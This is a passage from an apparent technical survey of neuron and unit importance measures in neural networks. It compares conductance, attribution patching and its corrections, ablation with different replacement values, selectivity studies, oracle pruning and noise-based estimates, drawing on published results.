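In Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, the path starts at the network's input. They choose a baseline input x′ that carries no information, such as a black image, and move from it to the actual input x in a straight line, x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives input feature j the credit

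IG(j) = (x(j) − x′(j)) · ∫ ∂S/∂x(j) dα.

Conductance is the part of this credit that flows through hidden unit i, added up over all input features:

conductance(i) = Σ (x(j) − x′(j)) · ∫ ∂S/∂a(i) · ∂a(i)/∂x(j) dα.

This was slow to compute, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. By the chain rule, the sum over features is the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path, so

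conductance(i) = ∫ ∂S/∂a(i) · da(i)/dα dα.

One runs the network on n inputs along the path, multiplies the gradient at each input by the change in the unit's activation since the previous input, and adds up the products. This takes n forward and n backward passes for all units together. The conductances in a layer add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that a unit's activation need not rise steadily as the input moves away from the baseline. If it rises and then falls, the later steps count with the opposite sign.

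The term "conductance" is now used more loosely. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* describes it as an integral along a straight line from a reference activation to the actual one. The original definition follows a path through inputs instead, and the two agree only in special cases.

Internal influence, an earlier measure, keeps only the averaged gradient, ∫ ∂S/∂a(i) dα, and leaves out the change in activation, so it can have the wrong sign. Suppose the baseline is 0, and an input of 1 gives a unit an activation of −1, which the network outputs as its score. The unit has lowered the score by 1, and its conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1.

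Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these scores with the effects of removing filters one at a time from two convolutional networks, an ImageNet classifier and a classifier of the sentiment in reviews. The table gives the average correlations over 100 inputs for each network. (These are ordinary Pearson correlations between the values, not rank correlations. For the images, they cover only the ten filters with the highest scores.)

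| Score | Image classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the first row as partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient in one large step. But that resemblance is desirable if the goal is to find out what happens when a single unit is removed.

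Conductance did better in a different test, in which simple classifiers were trained to tell five ImageNet classes apart using only the filters that each score ranked highest. Averaged over four sets of classes, accuracy with five filters was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters the gap was smaller, at 87.8% against 84.4%.

Conductance, a path method, was no more accurate than a single gradient in one test of removing several units together. Shrikumar and colleagues took a digit classifier and selected the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values on a black image. They reset these neurons to those values and compared the change in score with the sum of the predictions. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for conductance with ten steps and 255.3 for a single gradient times the difference from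 the black-image value. Conductance took 564 seconds and the single gradient 14. DeepLIFT, which has its own rules for passing credit through nonlinear functions, had a mean error of 145.7. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the single gradient's result, since the method fails wherever units saturate.

### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two ways in which it gives important units a score near zero.

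One failure of gradient scores involves attention. An attention head compares a "query" at one token with "keys" at others, and a softmax turns the matches into weights. If a weight is already close to 1, a small change to its key barely affects it, so the gradient is close to zero. Yet copying in the key from another sentence may redirect the head's attention completely. This is the same problem as with unit C, and AtP\* corrects it by computing the softmax exactly. It calculates the new attention weights for each replaced query or key, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

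The other failure can affect any unit, including MLP neurons. A unit can influence the score directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes L backward passes in a network with L layers, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. Of the three neurons whose ranks improved most in one test, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as this explanation would predict, but the third had no direct effect.

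Cancellation tends to depend on the particular input, so averaging over many inputs reduces it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for ranking neurons over a set of inputs, and AtP\* for a single pair of inputs. They assume the user will check the top-ranked units by actually patching them, but this check can miss a unit whose effect was underestimated. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining units to get a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

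RelP, a method from Arora and colleagues, changes the backward pass in a different way. For each input, it treats the divisor in normalisation, the attention weights and the smooth gating factor in each MLP neuron as constants, and halves the gradient wherever two varying quantities are multiplied. The network then behaves as if it were linear around that input. RelP with one backward pass was better than integrated gradients with ten at finding small sets of neurons that preserve subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. This test measures how well sets of neurons work together, so it doesn't show that RelP more accurately predicts the effect of removing each neuron.

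### Curvature in the rest of the network

These repairs target particular steps, whereas Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the curvature term of the Taylor expansion for the whole network. They argue that most of the error comes from the layers downstream of a unit, and that the curvature of the unit's own nonlinear function (the local curvature) does not predict it. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting attribution patching with the local curvature gave an error of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

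For MLP neurons, that comparison is weaker than it looks. The curvature of the score with respect to a neuron's sum z, where a = φ(z), is

s″(a)·φ′(z)² + s′(a)·φ″(z).

The first part comes from downstream and the second from the neuron's own function. Zhang and Wang's local correction uses φ″(z) but omits the factor s′(a), which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so the correction would predict the error badly even if the neuron's own function caused all of it.

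Their other results suggest that this function does matter a lot. Replacing a neuron's sum has the same effect as replacing its activation, so only the estimates can differ. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they took the gradient before the nonlinear function and 4.3% when they took it after. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen activations after the nonlinear function for this reason. The claim about downstream curvature is better supported for attention heads, whose outputs don't pass through a nonlinear function of their own.

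An attention head outputs a vector, so its change δ and its gradient are also vectors, and the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives H, called the Hessian. The curvature term is ½·δᵀHδ. We can compute Hδ without building H by taking the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiating the result. This Hessian-vector product takes one forward and two backward passes.

Zhang and Wang use it first to flag doubtful estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order score:

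reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|first-order score|).

High values mean low reliability. For the unit that contributes a², the value is 9/18 = 0.5. Among attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is therefore reasonable for filtering components but poor for judging any one of them.

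The correction adds ½·δᵀHδ to the estimated change in the score, leaving only the remainder R as error. If δ is large, R can be larger than the added term. Zhang and Wang then split the change into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each. Each step has a remainder of at most L·(|δ|/K)³/6, so the bound on the total over all K steps falls to L·|δ|³/(6K²).

### What the correction gains

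Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of models and tasks. In the name task, the model completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. In the year task, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and in the fact task, it supplies facts. The table shows the average error over the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

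| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

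In the first row, the activations change so much that a parabola fitted at the starting point overshoots, and one step more than doubles the error. Five steps bring it below the original value. In the other 13 combinations, one step lowers the error by 4% to 92%.

The paper's text reports much larger and more uniform reductions, of 72–90% for attention heads and 56–67% for MLP neurons before the nonlinear function. It describes them as reductions in the error of the top five, but they match the appendix's medians over all the measured components, most of which have small errors to begin with. In Pythia-410M, for example, the median error for heads fell from 4.1% to 1.1%. The top-five figures are more relevant to a ranking because they concern the units that someone would act on.

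In the same appendix, the correction improved scores for neurons after the nonlinear function by only 2–7%, because their median error was already just 4–6%. When ranking MLP neurons, taking the gradient after the nonlinear function helps more than the second-order correction and requires no extra computation.

On the fact task, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction agree with each other on Gemma-2-2B, but both are about 40% off the measured effects. The integrated gradients in this table move one head at a time, so with enough steps they should recover the measured effect exactly, and the multi-step correction should converge to the same value. On Pythia-410M's name task, going from 10 to 35 steps of integrated gradients changed the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Curvature can't easily explain an error that more steps don't reduce. A likelier cause is a mismatch between the replacement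 used to compute the gradients and the one used to measure the effects.

Improving the estimates changed the overall rankings very little. On GPT-2's name task, Kendall's rank correlation between the estimated and measured rankings was 0.568 before the one-step correction and 0.567 after it. The gains came from a few badly misjudged heads. Head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. On the year task, the ranking recovered 70% of the true top five heads before the five-step correction and 83% after it.

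### Measuring a few units exactly

Instead of improving the estimate of a unit's importance, one can measure it directly. The table lists the compute each method needs for one input, in a network with N units and L layers.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient × activation | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| AtP\* | under 4 | about L |
| Conductance with n steps | n | n |
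| Integrated gradients, one unit at a time, n steps | n·N | n·N |
| Second-order correction, one unit at a time, K steps | K·N | 2K·N |
| Replacing each unit and running the network again | N | 0 |

Correcting the estimate for one unit takes more passes than measuring its effect, so the correction can save time only if many units share the same passes. Zhang and Wang describe a shared calculation that covers all heads in two backward passes. But it gives unit i the sum of δ(i)·H(i,j)·δ(j) over every unit j, which includes its interactions with all the others, while the error of its own estimate involves only H(i,i). *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that for 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the interaction terms had a combined size of 77 times a head's own curvature in the median case. It also reports that one Hessian-vector product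 took as long as about 15 exact measurements run in batches.

Their method, published in October 2026, therefore uses exact measurements to correct the other estimates. It first uses attribution patching to score every neuron in an MLP layer (14,336 in Gemma-2-9B). It then sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates and measures eight random neurons from each group, 64 in all. It adds the median error in this sample, as a correction, to every estimate for an unmeasured neuron. It also spends 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, for a total of 256.

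One correction can work for thousands of neurons because their errors on a given prompt tend to have the same sign. However, the sample used to estimate it has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the median error from the 256 largest estimates, the correction nearly doubled the total error on two of three tasks.

On Gemma-2-9B, the method's mean error was 17% lower on the name task, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on facts than when the same running time was spent measuring only the largest estimates. Its error was a third to a half lower than that of plain attribution patching, whose error was already small, at 1.4–1.8% of the total effect. On the name task, plain attribution patching took 0.3 seconds per layer, the new method 2.7 seconds and measuring every neuron 125 seconds. A second-order correction of the 256 largest estimates took 18.7 seconds and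 left a larger error than the new method, mainly because it didn't correct the estimates for the other 14,080 neurons.

Zhang and colleagues also tried reusing corrections on new prompts. They measured some attention heads on 50 prompts, averaged the error in each head's estimates, and used that average to correct the head's average estimated effect on 100 new prompts. On facts, this lowered the error by 75–79% in two Qwen models. On the name task, it raised the error in one of these models by 52%, probably because they had measured each head mainly on the prompts where its estimates were largest.

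Adding the same number to thousands of estimates makes them more accurate but doesn't change their order, unless they are ranked by absolute size, in which case a positive and a negative estimate can trade places. The ten neurons with the largest effects were nearly always the same with or without this shift. Most of the improvement in a ranking comes from measuring the top candidates exactly. The shift is more useful for estimating the size of each effect.

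## Ablation and the choice of replacement value

Ablation fixes a unit's activation at a value that does not depend on the current input, then runs the network again. This measures the effect of the replacement exactly, so it can correct gradient scores, which rely on a straight-line estimate that curvature and saturation can distort. But the result depends on the replacement value, and choosing a different one can move a unit from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

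### One unit at a time

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the intact network on a batch of inputs and record the class score for each input.
2. Fix the activation of one hidden unit at the replacement value. For a channel, do this at every location.
3. Run the network again on the same batch, keeping all the weights and letting the later layers respond.
4. Subtract the new scores from the old ones and combine the differences into one number, such as their mean or mean square.
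5. Restore the unit and go back to step 2 for the next one.

Ablating each unit in turn takes one forward pass per unit for each batch, plus one for the intact network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) counts one evaluation for every attention head in every layer, which comes to 144 for BERT, an early language model. Ablating every neuron in the Qwen model that Koltcov and colleagues pruned would take 250,880 passes per batch. Storing the intact activations saves roughly half of the work, because each pass can then start at the ablated unit's own layer. Even so, ablating every unit is practical mainly for channels, attention heads and small networks. In a large language model, it is usually practical to ablate only a shortlist of neurons.

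### Lost information and false information

A unit fixed at a constant r sends v(k)·r to unit k of the next layer on every input, where v(k) is the weight connecting it to unit k. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, 2018) point out that this is the same as deleting the unit and adding v(k)·r to the bias of unit k. Zero ablation and mean ablation therefore remove the same connections and differ only in the resulting biases of the next layer.

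Ablation does two kinds of damage, which Li and Janson (2024) call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the current input. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement value. That value may make the input look like a different one, or it may combine with the other units' activations in a way that never occurred in training.

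In an example from Li and Janson, a two-class classifier relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, it can do no better than give each class a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value it has on an input from the other class, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. This replacement value is normal for the component, so a realistic value can raise the loss by more than removing the information would.

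Every constant deletes the same information. If two constants give a unit different scores, the difference must come from spoofing.

### Five replacement values

Zero is the simplest replacement value because it requires no data. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it a neutral value for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes an activation as a mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation also removes the mean.

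Computing the mean takes one run over a reference set, and the result depends on the set. The set could be the training data or the prompts of one task. Li and Janson's experiments use the prompts of one task, with a separate mean for each token position. The mean can also fall between the values that a unit takes. Unit C in the six-unit network is always 0 or 3, but its mean is 0.5.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value. They sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin. They reason that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving it away from this default adds noise to the later layers. For a ReLU unit that is usually off, the most common value is zero.

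Resampling replaces a unit's value with its value on another input, drawn at random. Because the network really produces each of these values, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, consider resampling probably the most principled choice. Their study mainly concerned how later layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model compensate for an ablated layer. Resampling was noisy: they averaged over values from 15 other prompts and still saw large differences between individual replacements. Using 15 replacements also requires 15 forward passes per unit.

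Activation patching takes the replacement value from a contrasting input instead of a random one. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because a contrasting sentence shares most of its words with the original, so its activations can still carry information about the current input.

Their own method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant r that minimises the average loss over the data,

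r\* = the value of r that minimises E[L(output with the unit fixed at r, output of the intact network)].

The loss compares the ablated network's output with the intact network's output, not with the correct labels, so a replacement that improves the answers still counts as a change. Li and Janson prove that no replacement drawn independently of the input can give a lower loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses that constants give, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

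The optimal replacement value r\* has no general formula, so the search for it starts from the mean and uses gradient descent, which takes many forward and backward passes for each unit. If the output is a linear function of the activation, with a slope that does not depend on the activation, and the loss is the squared error, the optimal value is the mean. Mean ablation is therefore a reasonable shortcut where the later layers are roughly linear.

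### Units F and C

Two units of the six-unit network show how much depends on the value. The effects in the table are for the input studied. The last two columns give the average squared change in the class score over the whole data, which serves as the loss for the optimal value. (The table assumes that F's most common value is its mean, 5.)

| Replacement value | Effect, F | Effect, C | Squared change over the data, F | Squared change over the data, C |
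|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 4 | 25 | 2.67 |
| Mean | 0 | 2 | 0.0001 | 4 |
| Most common value | 0 | 4 | 0.0001 | 2.67 |
| From another input, averaged | 0 | 3.33 | 0.0002 | 4.44 |
| Optimal | 0 | 3.33 | 0.0001 | 2.22 |

Setting unit F to zero lowers performance by 5 points, but almost none of this drop comes from lost information, because F acts like a bias. Mean ablation, which replaces F with its average value, gives it an importance score of 0.

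C's term in the score falls from 4 to 0 when C is set to zero, and to 2 when C is set to its mean. When C is replaced with its values from other inputs, five in six are 0 and lower the term by 4, while one in six is 3 and leaves it unchanged, so the average effect is 5/6 × 4 = 3.33. Mean ablation gives a smaller effect because C's term is 2 at the mean activation, while the term's average over the data is only 4/6, or 0.67. For a unit with a straight-line term, such as A, mean ablation and replacement with values from other inputs give the same average effect, 2.

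The rankings change with the replacement value. Under zero ablation, F ranks first, and A and C tie behind it with scores of 4. Under mean ablation, A and C tie for first with scores of 2, and F falls to the bottom with the redundant pair D and E. When the replacement values come from other inputs, C alone ranks first.

Replacing a unit with its mean causes a smaller change than replacing it with zero for F, but not for C. Fixing C at 0.5 subtracts 2 points on the inputs where it was active and adds 2 points on the five in six where it was silent, for an average squared change of 4. Fixing it at zero changes nothing on the silent inputs, so the average falls to 16/6, or 2.67. The value that minimizes the average is 1/6.

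### Which value does the least harm

The replacement value that does the least damage differs between published comparisons, as it does between F and C. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) replaced a growing number of feature maps in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with either zero or the mean activation at each location. Accuracy fell significantly faster with the mean than with zero. This would happen if many channels were usually off, like C.

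Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this result in general. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, with up to 50 random initialisations for each setting. Whether zero or the mean was the better replacement value depended on the activation function, the order of removal and the regularisation (the technique used to prevent overfitting). For networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, zero did less harm than the mean, and the difference was large in the second layer. For networks trained with a penalty on large weights instead, the mean was sometimes better.

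Li and Janson offer an explanation that fits the dropout result. Dropout repeatedly sets units to zero during training, so the later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. A drawback is that dropout also encourages a network to spread the same information over many units, which lowers the ablation scores of all of them.

Pochinkov and colleagues fixed randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of four transformers, gradually increasing the number fixed at once. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three of the models with half of these neurons fixed. Mistral 7B predicts the next token, RoBERTa fills in hidden words and ViT classifies images.

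| Replacement value | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampling, best variant | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Fixing neurons at their most common value usually harmed the language models least, but by a small margin. In ViT, the differences between the top three were well within the variation between random seeds. With 90% of the neurons fixed, the order in RoBERTa reversed: 11.2% for zero, 10.5% for the mean and 6.4% for the most common value.

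Resampling's poor results are weak evidence about the method as McGrath and colleagues use it. Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, not from ordinary data. They also replaced thousands of neurons together, so the false information had a far larger effect than it would if only one unit were ablated. They avoided MLP neurons because those neurons' activation functions favour positive values, so their results may not apply to the units usually ranked in language models.

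Replacing a unit's activation with zero or with its mean can give very different results only if the mean is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most associated with each of a series of grammatical phenomena in seven language models. In five of the models, mean activations were close to zero, and the Pearson correlation between the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation was 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose units often have means well away from zero. Results from GPT-2, which much of this literature studies, may therefore exaggerate how much the choice matters in newer models.

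Groups of components with large effects tend to stand out whether they are replaced with zero or the mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the mean, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. However, ablating neurons to the mean consistently gave more variable results than ablating them to zero in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that grade the answers of other models.

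Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting input can reduce accuracy more than replacing it with zero or the mean. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons most important for language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points with values from a contrasting input, 8.5 with zero and 6.2 with the mean. The contrasting values probably had a larger effect because they brought in information that favoured the wrong answer. With all three replacements, accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than a point.

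Li and Janson made the most careful comparison for single components. They ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. So most of the damage that the usual methods measured was spoofing. The gain from optimal ablation may be much smaller for a single neuron, because the search can adjust only one number, compared with 64 for a head and 768 for an MLP layer.

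### Why the gentlest value may be wrong for a ranking

Optimal ablation measures how well the network could do without a unit's information, which is one sensible definition of importance. Someone who will delete a unit and leave the biases alone needs the score under zero ablation, because deleting F this way lowers performance by 5 points. If they also adjust the next layer's biases, deleting F doesn't lower performance, and the mean or the optimal value gives the right score. To explain why a model chose "Mary" over "John", one needs a replacement value from a contrasting input that changes the names and little else.

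A replacement value that disrupts the network little can also hide what a unit does. Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constant may let the network solve the task by a route it does not normally use. They consider this unlikely on complex tasks, because spare routes would waste capacity, but the compensation that McGrath and colleagues observed makes their argument less reassuring.

Low damage alone does not show that a replacement value ranks units correctly. A value that halved the damage from removing each unit would leave the ranking unchanged. Pochinkov and colleagues removed random sets of neurons, so they compared total damage and did not rank individual neurons.

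Evidence about the rankings themselves is scarcer. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from contrasting sentences, in which other names replaced the original ones. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. These results support using almost any value other than zero in GPT-2 small, provided one accepts the contrasting sentences as the standard. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by single ablations, to find backup heads, and its measure of success ranged from 0.603 to 0.753 depending on the replacement value.

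Preferring the harshest replacement value also has a weakness. *Thinking Sparks!* chose zero partly because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of attention heads from another. Larger differences between scores are convenient, but zero ablation would also separate F from the other units, for a reason unrelated to information about the input.

For most questions about what a unit contributes to a prediction, the unit's mean activation is a reasonable default replacement value, and its activations on several other inputs are better if there is enough compute. Scoring the top units with zero ablation as well takes little compute and is a useful check, since a unit that ranks high only under zero ablation probably works like a bias. Gradient scores can estimate these effects only if they use the same replacement value.

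### Do selective units matter more?

Some units respond strongly to one class and weakly to the rest, and it would be natural to expect these to be the important ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this with zero ablation. They defined the selectivity of a unit as

selectivity = (m − q)/(m + q),

where m is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and q is its mean activation on all the others. A unit with means of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1.

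Morcos and colleagues then fixed each unit at zero and measured the change in the loss on test data. Among the units of a small digit classifier, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and this change was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. In a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading.

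Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. They removed units from two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Each class makes up only 1/365 of the test, so losing 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

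Many other units were like the bed unit. In the last convolutional layer of that network, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but more than half of these removals lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. The largest such drop was 50 points. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

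The largest loss among 365 classes will be sizeable by chance alone, especially with 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's activations into random directions, each mixing many units, and removing those directions one at a time. The largest single-class losses were smaller than those from removing real units.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding for overall accuracy, which fell less when they removed more selective units. But selectivity did predict the largest loss for any single class. A simple model used each unit's selectivity for the various classes to predict which class its removal would hurt most. It was right for 38% of the units in networks it had not seen, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. The two groups' measurements are compatible, and Zhou and colleagues' are the relevant ones for ranking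 units by their effect on one class score.

Amjad and colleagues found another reason for the weak correlations. In their networks, selectivity was higher in the later layers, but removing units did more damage in the earlier ones. Pooling the layers can hide or reverse a relationship that exists within each layer, an effect called Simpson's paradox. When they removed units from one layer at a time in ReLU networks, the selective and informative units mattered more. In the third hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, removing about 70 active units out of 250 made classification impossible, while removing all the others had almost no effect.

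This explanation does not fully account for the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found. They also examined each layer separately, and most of the correlation came from the early layers, with no relationship in the later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues' results for such networks were inconclusive.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units of each layer into 16 equal groups for a given class, based on how much more active each unit was on that class than on others and how active it was on average. They set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranked predictions. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of three other ImageNet classifiers (VGG16, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2).

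In all four networks, removing the units that were both highly selective and highly active did the most damage. Removing selective units with low activity had little effect, although a simple classifier could often identify the class from their activations. In AlexNet, removing the most selective and active group from the third convolutional layer pushed the class "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, while "junco" (a small bird) never fell by more than 60, no matter which group was removed or from which layer. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, other groups mattered too.

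The damage therefore depends on more than selectivity. Activity may matter partly because the replacement value was zero, which is further from the normal activation of a highly active unit than from that of a less active one. Hayne and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with units set to their mean activations, which would have separated a unit's information from its constant contribution. They also removed a sixteenth of a layer at a time, so their results describe groups of units, not single units.

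### Removal effects before and after retraining

Researchers often retrain a pruned network to recover some of the lost accuracy. They have long assumed that the best units to remove before retraining are those whose removal raises the training loss least. Choosing units this way is called oracle pruning, and the gradient scores of Mozer and Smolensky and of Molchanov and colleagues are meant to approximate it.

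Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained about 37,000 models to test the assumption that a lower training loss right after pruning predicts higher accuracy after retraining. They pruned each network in many different ways, recorded the training loss after each removal, then retrained the pruned network and measured its accuracy on test data. If the assumption holds, loss before retraining and accuracy afterwards should have a clearly negative correlation.

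The correlation held in a digit classifier with only ten filters or neurons per layer, small enough to try every combination. With 20% of the filters removed from one convolutional layer, Kendall's correlation was between −0.60 and −0.76. It weakened as more filters were removed. With half of the filters removed from all three convolutional layers it was −0.14, and with 80% removed from the first layer alone it was +0.24. Harder datasets and wider or deeper versions of the network also weakened it.

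When random halves of the filters in each layer were removed from larger networks, the correlation was only 0.02 for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet18 on ImageNet. In VGG19, 71% of the random choices gave a more accurate network after retraining than the choice with the lowest loss before retraining, compared with only 25% in ResNet56 and 37% in ResNet18.

These numbers are strong evidence that the loss after a large removal poorly predicts accuracy after retraining, but weaker evidence against ranking single units. Random halves of a layer's filters resemble one another much more than the best and worst halves would, so even a useful score might correlate weakly within such a sample. Feng and colleagues also never compared removing the lowest-ranked units with removing the highest-ranked ones.

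They note that, without retraining, criteria derived from oracle pruning still do better than removing the smallest weights. The loss predicts the final accuracy much better when measured after even brief retraining. Anyone who plans to retrain can therefore compare a few candidate sets of units after retraining briefly, instead of relying only on the effects of removing them.

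## Noise as a way to estimate importance

A noise method adds random numbers to the activations of hidden units, runs the network again, and computes a noise score for each unit from the changes in the class score. It needs only forward passes, and it can disturb a unit by any amount between the tiny change considered by a gradient and the full removal used in ablation. The noise can be added to one unit at a time or to all of them at once. These two procedures measure different things, and neither is a low-compute substitute for a backward pass.

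### Noise in one unit

Add a random number ε, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to one unit's activation a, and let the later layers respond. Record the change in the class score, then repeat with new random numbers. If s(a) is the class score as a function of the activation, then for small noise

change = s(a + ε) − s(a) ≈ s′(a)·ε + ½·s″(a)·ε².

On average, the first term is zero and ε² equals σ². Therefore

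mean change ≈ ½·σ²·s″(a),

root-mean-square change ≈ σ·|s′(a)|.

The spread of the changes in the score gives the size of the gradient without its sign, and their mean gives the curvature. For example, the unit that contributes a² to the score has a gradient of 6 and a curvature of 2 when its activation is 3. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to that activation produces a root-mean-square change of 0.6 and a mean change of 0.01.

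The mean change is hard to measure because it is small compared with the variation among individual changes. After 3,600 passes, its standard error is still 0.01, as large as the mean. Using each random number twice, once added and once subtracted, helps because the gradient's contributions cancel, leaving only the curvature's contribution.

The rule for the spread also holds for pixels. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016) used it to predict how strongly Gaussian noise in a photograph would disturb a classifier's output, and derived a score proportional to the gradient's magnitude.

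When the noise is small, this procedure takes many more passes than necessary. Estimating the spread to within 10% takes about 50 passes, but a single pass is enough to get the gradient, including its sign. In that pass, we change the activation by a small known amount, then divide the change in the score by that amount.

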